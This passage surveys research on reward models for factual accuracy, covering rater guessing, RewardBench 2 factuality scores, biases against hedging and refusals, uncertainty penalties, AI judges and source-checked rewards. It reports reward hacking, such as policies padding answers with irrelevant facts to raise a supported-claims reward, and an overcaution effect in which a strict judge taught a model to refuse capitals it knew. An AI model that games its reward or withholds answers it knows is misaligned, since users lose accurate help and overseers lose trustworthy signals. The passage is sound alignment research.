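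In the earlier example of medical answers, 80% of raters guessed about correctness but all could judge style, so a wrong but well-written answer scored about 0.8 higher than a correct but clumsy one. If the developer knows how often raters guess on each kind of pair, they can model a 58% vote for the correct answer as 80% coin flips and 20% informed votes that favour it by nine to one. This adjustment raises the reward for correctness from 0.32 to 2.2 and leaves the reward for style at 1.1, so the correct but clumsy answer now scores 1.1 higher than the wrong but well-written one.

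Giving factuality more weight doesn't help a reward model recognise facts, though. If the model has learned to treat precise figures and confident wording as signs of accuracy, the extra weight could raise the score of the dangerous answer about the two drugs.

Researchers have mostly tested the other methods on general preferences. Huang and colleagues' method can represent a rater who calls ties to avoid committing, which is close to "can't tell", but they mainly measured win rates, not accuracy. The benchmark averages for ordinal regression, and for rewards with a mean and a spread, combine facts with chat, safety and reasoning. Padmakumar and colleagues found no improvement on prompts with a single correct answer. REALM has the clearest gain on such questions, but it didn't learn from preference pairs.

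### How well do reward models judge facts?

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models on six kinds of task. The factuality section has 475 prompts. For each prompt, a reward model must give its highest score to the one accurate answer among four, so random guessing would score 25%.

Another section has 102 questions with several equally correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well on these questions if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between correct and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the correct ones. It can still score "red" slightly above "green".

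| Model | Factuality | Ties | Average of all six sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | 87.2 | 90.1 | 82.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 76.2 | 67.7 | 74.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5 | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3 | 67.2 | 75.4 |

The Claude and Gemini models in this table are several generations old, and current ones may well score higher. For hard questions, though, the way the researchers built the factuality section matters more. They had two language models judge each answer independently, kept a label only if both agreed, and then spot-checked the results. This removes the answers the judges disagreed on, which are probably among the hardest, and keeps any mistake they share. A score of 85% is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on drug interactions that neither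 judge knew.

The tie questions don't test what happens when raters lack knowledge, because anyone can see that red and green are both in the rainbow. A reward model could do perfectly on them and still give equal scores to a safe and a dangerous answer about drugs. Some newer work also leaves them out, such as *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which dropped all 102 because they didn't fit its evaluation method.

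### Do they prefer confident wrong answers?

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. They used questions with known answers and added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some of the answers. A good reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one last.

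All five reward models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. The correct answer in the drug example faces a similar disadvantage. It may be a smaller one, because "the danger depends on the dose" gives the user medical information, while "I'm not entirely sure" only expresses doubt.

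A reward model could learn this preference against hedging even from perfect labels. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that language models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones. Suppose that every training pair contains one correct and one wrong answer, hedged independently at these rates. When only one is hedged, the hedged answer is wrong about 72% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.0 in favour of the unhedged answer. Penalising hedges would then be useful on average but wrong for the drug answers. It would also miss most errors, since about three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge.

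Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining. They compared a reward model's internal activations on hedged and direct versions of the same answers, found the average difference, and removed the part of each activation that lay in that direction. The reward models then chose hedged correct answers more often. They now preferred hedged answers on questions they had judged incorrectly before the change, but still preferred direct answers on those they had judged correctly, so their activations must have contained some information about which judgments were unreliable. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

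The same approach worked less consistently for answers that ended with a confidence level of low, medium or high. At full strength, it raised the correlation between the confidence level a reward model favoured and the model's correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. It also could not stop reward models from favouring users' wrong suggestions without causing other problems. The models favoured these suggestions between 24% and 63% of the time, even on questions they had judged correctly when the user suggested nothing.

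Reward models also undervalue answers that say the information isn't available. In *RAGferee*, Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues tested four general reward models on questions that came with documents. When the documents didn't contain the answer, the models scored a refusal above an unsupported answer only 8% to 31% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. When the documents did contain it, they correctly scored an answer above a refusal 79% to 93% of the time. The researchers then trained new reward models on 4,000 pairs, about a tenth of which rewarded a refusal. The new models correctly favoured the refusal 66% to 83% of the time and did about as well as the best earlier model on answerable questions. So the bias against refusals seems to come largely from the training pairs, and a few hundred pairs that reward refusals can correct much of it.

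### What does a policy do with an uncertain reward?

If the two answers about the drugs have the same reward, a policy that already gave the wrong one will keep giving it. In practice, the rewards are seldom equal, because style also affects them and can outweigh a small reward for correctness. If correctness adds 0.1 to answer A's reward and style adds 1.1 to B's, the best policy multiplies its odds of giving B rather than A by 2.7 when the penalty strength β is 1.

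Developers can make the policy more cautious by subtracting a penalty when the reward itself is uncertain. They might train several reward models, called an ensemble, and measure how much their scores for an answer differ, or use one of the models described earlier that predict a spread. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive how large the penalty should be. They imagine an adversary who can make the possible rewards worse but pays a price for moving far from what the reward model predicts. The worst outcome for the policy is then

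adjusted reward = −β · ln(average of e^(−r/β))

where the average covers all the possible rewards r. If these follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes

adjusted reward = μ − σ²/(2β)

With a very large β, this is the mean. As β approaches zero, the first formula approaches the lowest possible reward. Researchers had already used averages, lowest scores and variance penalties with ensembles, and the derivation shows that all three are versions of the same rule.

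Suppose ten reward models score three answers to the drug question, and β is 1. Answer C is also correct, but mentions a recent finding that most of the training data didn't cover.

| Answer | Scores from ten reward models | Mean | Lowest score | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct and hedged | 2 from all ten | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| B, wrong and confident | 4 from eight, 0 from two | 3.2 | 0 | 1.8 |
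| C, correct and unusual | 5 from five, 1 from five | 3.0 | 1 | 0.8 |

Training on the mean would multiply the policy's odds of giving B rather than A by 3.3. Training with the penalty would multiply them by 0.8, making A more likely relative to B. But the penalty also ranks C last, below the dangerous answer, although C is correct and possibly the most useful. Disagreement among reward models can mean that an answer is wrong, or only that it is unlike the answers they trained on. A policy trained this way may avoid correct answers that are rare, new or specialised.

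The size of the penalty is also hard to get right. With a β of 0.25, the formula for a normal distribution gives B a reward of −2.5, although none of the ten models scored it below 0. Hahami and colleagues warn about this kind of overshooting. They also calculate that a variance estimated from five reward models has a relative error of about 71%.

Two other limits matter more for facts that raters can't check. First, if the reward models are equally uncertain about A and B because they have learned nothing about the drugs, the penalty lowers both scores by the same amount, and style still determines which answer scores higher. The penalty helps when uncertainty differs between answers. For example, it can favour advice to ask a pharmacist over a specific claim that the reward models are uncertain about.

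Second, the penalty doesn't detect a shared error. If all ten reward models learned from lay raters who trusted confident wording, they might all give B a score of 4. The variance, and therefore the penalty, would then be zero. The penalty relies on the assumption, stated in Singha (2026), *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, that the possible error in the reward grows with uncertainty. This assumption fails when lay raters unanimously prefer the dangerous answer.

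Singha's method lowers the reward both when an ensemble's predictions differ and when raters disagree. It reduced reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward without doing the intended task, by up to 93.6% compared with standard methods. But the tests used grid games, simulated robots and simulated raters.

The arguments for similar methods also concern reliability in general. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) subtracts a multiple of the estimated uncertainty from the reward during training, to keep the policy away from answers that the reward model can't score confidently. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three options, one with a high but unreliable estimated reward and two with more dependable estimates. A policy that puts less weight on the first option gets a higher reward on average. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large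 Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) chooses between finished answers using a lower confidence bound, which is a value that the true reward probably exceeds. Reducing overestimated rewards may well reduce false statements, but this needs to be tested on factual questions.

A more direct way to discourage guessing is to reward "I don't know". *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives a policy 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If the policy has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when

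p > λ / (1 + λ)

The policy should answer when it is more than 50% sure if λ is 1, and more than 99% sure if λ is 100, which the paper gives as an example for medical diagnosis. This is much like paying raters to skip, but the developer must know which answers are correct. For facts that raters can't check, the developer needs another source of correct answers.

### Can an AI judge supply the missing knowledge?

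A language model used as a judge may answer pharmacology questions better than a lay rater, but it can share the raters' weaknesses. According to earlier research cited in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), AI judges tend to overrate wrong answers when they have no reference answer. Averaging the scores of several judges doesn't remove an error they all make.

A reference answer helps less if it conflicts with what the judge learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced reference answers with different ones and told judges to grade against them. The judges graded less accurately, apparently because they relied on their own knowledge. This drop in accuracy almost disappeared when the replacement matched that knowledge. A pharmacist's reference answer might have little effect on a judge that has learned that the two drugs are safe together.

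Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied what a policy learns from such judges. In 814 runs, they trained two small language models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" scored 0.5, so answering had a higher expected reward only when the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer.

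At its usual threshold, one AI judge accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong. A Llama model trained with this judge gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 for one trained with an answer key. The false answers that the judge rewarded mostly did not carry over to new questions. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the model trained with it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points.

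Making the judge stricter caused a worse problem, because Llama learned to withhold correct answers. At the strictest setting, the judge accepted only answers that it rated more than 98% likely to be right. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it rated that answer 96% likely. The 750 training questions included 12 that Llama answered correctly about capitals of former states, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama was tested on other former-state capitals that it had named correctly before, none of which had appeared in training, and it answered "I don't know" for 98% of them. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama still gave the right answer for 94% of the capitals it had refused to name.

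A few judgments were enough to cause this. The researchers took a less strict grader, which accepted about as many answers as the answer key did, and changed only the 12 verdicts by hand. Llama refused to answer 5% of the new questions about capitals of former states when the grader accepted all 12 answers, and 90% when it rejected them all. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because the judges were uncertain about similar answers. The problem didn't show up in overall accuracy or the total number of refusals.

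If uncertainty is penalized and a judge is slightly unsure about drug interactions, a strict threshold could teach the policy to refuse nearly every question about them, including those it would answer correctly.

The study also found that accurate grading taught the models surprisingly few facts. Training with an answer key, a much stronger judge (Claude Sonnet 5.5) or a judge that could see the reference answer corrected only about one answer in a hundred on new questions in each case. Training mostly taught the models to use their own uncertainty to decide when to answer. Yue and Vance therefore tried training without a judge. They rewarded a model for giving the answer that most of its earlier attempts agreed on, and for saying "I don't know" when those attempts disagreed. On new questions, the resulting models scored within 0.2 points, out of 100, of those trained with the answer key,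 and they declined to answer for only about a tenth of the former-state capitals they knew.

This is a strong result for short questions that a model can often answer already, but it is less reassuring for shared misconceptions. If most of a model's attempts say that the two drugs are safe together, this reward would reinforce the error. Both models were also small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and more training questions might teach more facts.

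AI judges don't remove the need for expert labels when measuring accuracy either. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction can reduce the number of correct labels needed by more than half. An evaluation that would take 1,000 labels from pharmacists would still take at least 500 with such a judge.

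### Rewards from retrieved sources

A developer can instead check answers against documents. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) collected up to ten web pages for each training prompt. For each answer the policy wrote, a search program selected the eight most relevant passages, and a language model checked whether any of them contradicted the answer. The answer earned a reward of 1 if the model found no contradictions and 0 otherwise.

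The researchers compared this reward with several others on Qwen3-8B. The table shows the percentage of claims in long answers that were false, the percentage of short questions answered wrongly, and the score on AlpacaEval, a general test in which a language model judges answers in place of people.

| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
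| DPO on pairs ranked by factual accuracy | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| AI judge's rating of overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| Share of claims that sources support | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Check for any contradiction | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

These gains are in factual accuracy, and a general preference test would not have shown them. The AI judge's rating was the best reward by AlpacaEval score alone, but it increased false claims in long answers. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. Rewarding the share of supported claims reduced errors, but the policy could also raise this reward by adding irrelevant facts or stating the obvious, and its AlpacaEval score fell sharply.

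The contradiction check mainly trained the model to leave out claims it was likely to get wrong. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the model declined to answer 55.2% of them, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, almost the same as the 20.2% before training. Yue and Vance likewise found that better rewards have much more effect on when a model answers than on which facts it can get right.

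"I don't know" earned the same reward as a correct answer, so a policy could have earned the maximum reward by never answering. The penalty for moving away from the original model prevented this. When the researchers made that penalty too weak, the policy wrote very short, uninformative answers.

Checking answers against sources can miss false claims, because the check gives a full reward whenever it finds no contradiction, even if none of the passages mention the claim. The confident wrong answer about the drug interaction would earn 0 if the web pages described the interaction, but it could earn 1 if they covered only each drug's ordinary side effects. The researchers also left out prompts for which they found fewer than three documents. Obscure subjects, which raters are least able to judge, are therefore likely to be underrepresented in training, as they are when a company discards "can't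 tell" labels.

Documents also help a learned reward model, provided it trains with them. When Coman and colleagues removed the documents from training, their reward models' overall accuracy on questions and summaries fell from 70–76% to 52–57%. Existing reward models don't learn to use documents by training on general preference data. In *RAG-Reward*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) found that models with over 90% accuracy on chat, safety and reasoning scored below 80% on answers based on supplied documents, and did worse on questions than on summaries or descriptions.

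OpenAI's o3-mini labelled the answers for that test, comparing them for unsupported claims, completeness, length and use of sources. It agreed with people on 81% of a sample of pairs. It also confirmed 97% of its own earlier choices, which only shows that its judgments were stable. The documents were the standard of truth throughout. The instructions required answers to follow them even where they contradicted what the model had learned, so a reward based on this standard would pass on any mistake in the documents.
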